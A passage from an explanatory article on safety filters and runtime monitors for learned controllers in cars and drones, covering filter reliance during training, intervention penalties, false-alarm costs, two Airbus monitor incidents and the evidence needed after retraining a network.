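Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that this can happen, and don't claim to know how common it is. Without the monitor, even version 5 crashed about once every two kilometres in the heavier traffic, so it was far from ready for a real road. All five versions came from the same training process, and in the simulation the monitor's braking could prevent accidents but not cause them. In normal traffic, versions 2 and 5 had almost the same crash rate with the monitor, at 0.120 and 0.125 crashes per kilometre.

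Nobody seems to have published a replication, which would need several training runs and a better driver. The fallback layer in *SafetyNet* kept collisions close to zero whether its planner had learned from little data or a lot, so the effect isn't inevitable.

### Training with a safety filter switched on

Engineers can leave a safety filter on while a network learns, so that the network's early mistakes don't damage the machine. The network may learn to avoid commands that the filter would change, or it may come to rely on the filter to correct them.

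A network comes to rely on the filter because the network's reward depends on the corrected command. If a filter limits a motor to 10 volts, commands of 11, 15 and 200 volts all become 10 volts and earn the same reward, so training does not favor 11 volts over 200. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. A constant penalty discourages the network from exceeding the limit, but it is the same for 11 volts as for 200. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction also encourages the network to exceed the limit by less. In the earlier studies that Markgraf and colleagues review, networks trained with proportional penalties often outperformed those trained with constant penalties or none.

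Another option is to make the filter part of the network during training, so the learning algorithm can calculate how each request affects the corrected command. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm in this arrangement, because a small change to an excessive request doesn't change the corrected command. With a suitable penalty, however, this arrangement can match or outperform the usual one.

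Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a simulated drone came to rely on its filter. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but its position limits cut off the outer edges of the path, so the filter intervened if the network followed the path exactly. The penalty for each correction by the filter was α times the correction squared. They then tested the trained networks with and without the filter, with a maximum possible score of 250.

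| Training method | Score with the filter | Score without the filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

Networks trained with a small penalty flew well with the filter and very badly without it. At α = 10, the average score was the same with or without the filter and less than 2% below the best result, so the networks relied on the filter much less in exchange for a slightly lower score. But scores without the filter varied widely, and all the networks still broke limits when it was off, so the filter is still needed even with a penalty.

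On a real drone, the best network trained with the filter scored 316. A network trained without the filter but penalised for breaking limits scored 312, and one trained with neither scored 264. The penalty alone therefore produced most of the improvement in performance, although the filter also reduced the number of violations during training.

A large penalty can make a network too cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), increasing the penalty made a simulated running robot safer but lowered its score.

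*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't have to reduce performance. Such a filter intervenes only if a command could take the system out of the largest possible recoverable set. The network can still use every safe command, and the filter replaces every unsafe one with a safe one, so the network can do as well with the filter as the best safe controller. According to the proof, the network approaches this performance after enough training if training starts in a recoverable state and the same filter stays on afterwards.

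Oh and colleagues also tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs for each. A filter that simulated the effect of each command prevented all violations during training, and networks trained with it scored at least as well as those trained without a filter. A learned approximation of a perfect filter let some violations through, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

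This proof doesn't require a penalty, because it concerns only the performance of the network and filter together. But a real filter is imperfect, so relying on it increases the risk. Suppose a filter fails to correct one dangerous command in 100,000. If the network issues one dangerous command every ten hours, there is one accident every million hours. If the network relies on the filter and issues 100 an hour, there is one every 1,000 hours.

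Penalising interventions discourages only the mistakes that the filter or monitor detects, so a larger share of the mistakes that remain after training may be ones it misses. Terrosi and colleagues raise this possibility for networks that learn from a monitor's alerts, but leave it for future research. In a simulator, engineers could also penalise collisions, which would discourage mistakes whether or not the monitor detects them.

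### What false alarms cost

A monitor that runs ten checks a second, with a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ per check, intervenes needlessly about once every three hours.

In the example at the start of this section, the network produced a dangerous output every 10,000 hours and the monitor caught nearly all of them. The monitor prevents about one accident in 10,000 hours but raises 3,600 false alarms in the same time. If one in 3,600 of the resulting emergency stops causes an equally serious accident, for example because the car behind can't stop in time, the monitor causes as many accidents as it prevents.

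Retraining can also change the number of false alarms. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the monitor Terrosi and colleagues tested raised a false alarm in 0.4% of checks with version 1 of the network and 0.8% with version 5. At ten checks a second, that is 144 and 288 false alarms an hour, although several in a row may have had the same cause.

Littlewood and Rushby describe two aircraft incidents that show how difficult the choice can be. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor could detect the low fuel level, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. But a needless fuel warning only makes the pilots run through some checks, so Littlewood and Rushby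 recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would reveal such a problem much earlier.

In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to regain control. Its program worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data, and the reset was dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for that system.

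### Evidence to collect after retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. For each new version, a designer should therefore find out:

- how often the network produces dangerous outputs in simulation with the monitor off;
- what share of these outputs the monitor misses, and in which situations;
- how often accidents happen with the monitor on, including any that its interventions cause;
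- how often the monitor raises false alarms;
- whether the network still satisfies every assumption behind the monitor's settings, such as the top speed that Nesti and colleagues relied on for their rover.

The monitor's miss rate becomes harder to measure as the network improves. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 dangerous outputs without a miss. A network that produces 10⁻⁴ dangerous outputs an hour would need 30 million hours to produce that many. Engineers can get these outputs sooner by simulating difficult situations, but they must then show that the simulations represent the situations the network will encounter. Testing the monitor on the old network's mistakes would be easier, but it would not have revealed the drop in effectiveness between versions 2 and 5.

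Engineers also have to record why the new evidence is sufficient. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for written safety arguments about systems with learned components, including one for monitors and one for later changes. The templates include "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim, which engineers must answer with evidence. After retraining, one defeater would be that the monitor's miss rate was measured with an earlier network.

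If a monitor's safety proof covers every command the network could issue, engineers need less new evidence after retraining the network. With a clutch controller, for example, they have to test comfort and count interventions again, but they don't have to prove again that the limiter works.
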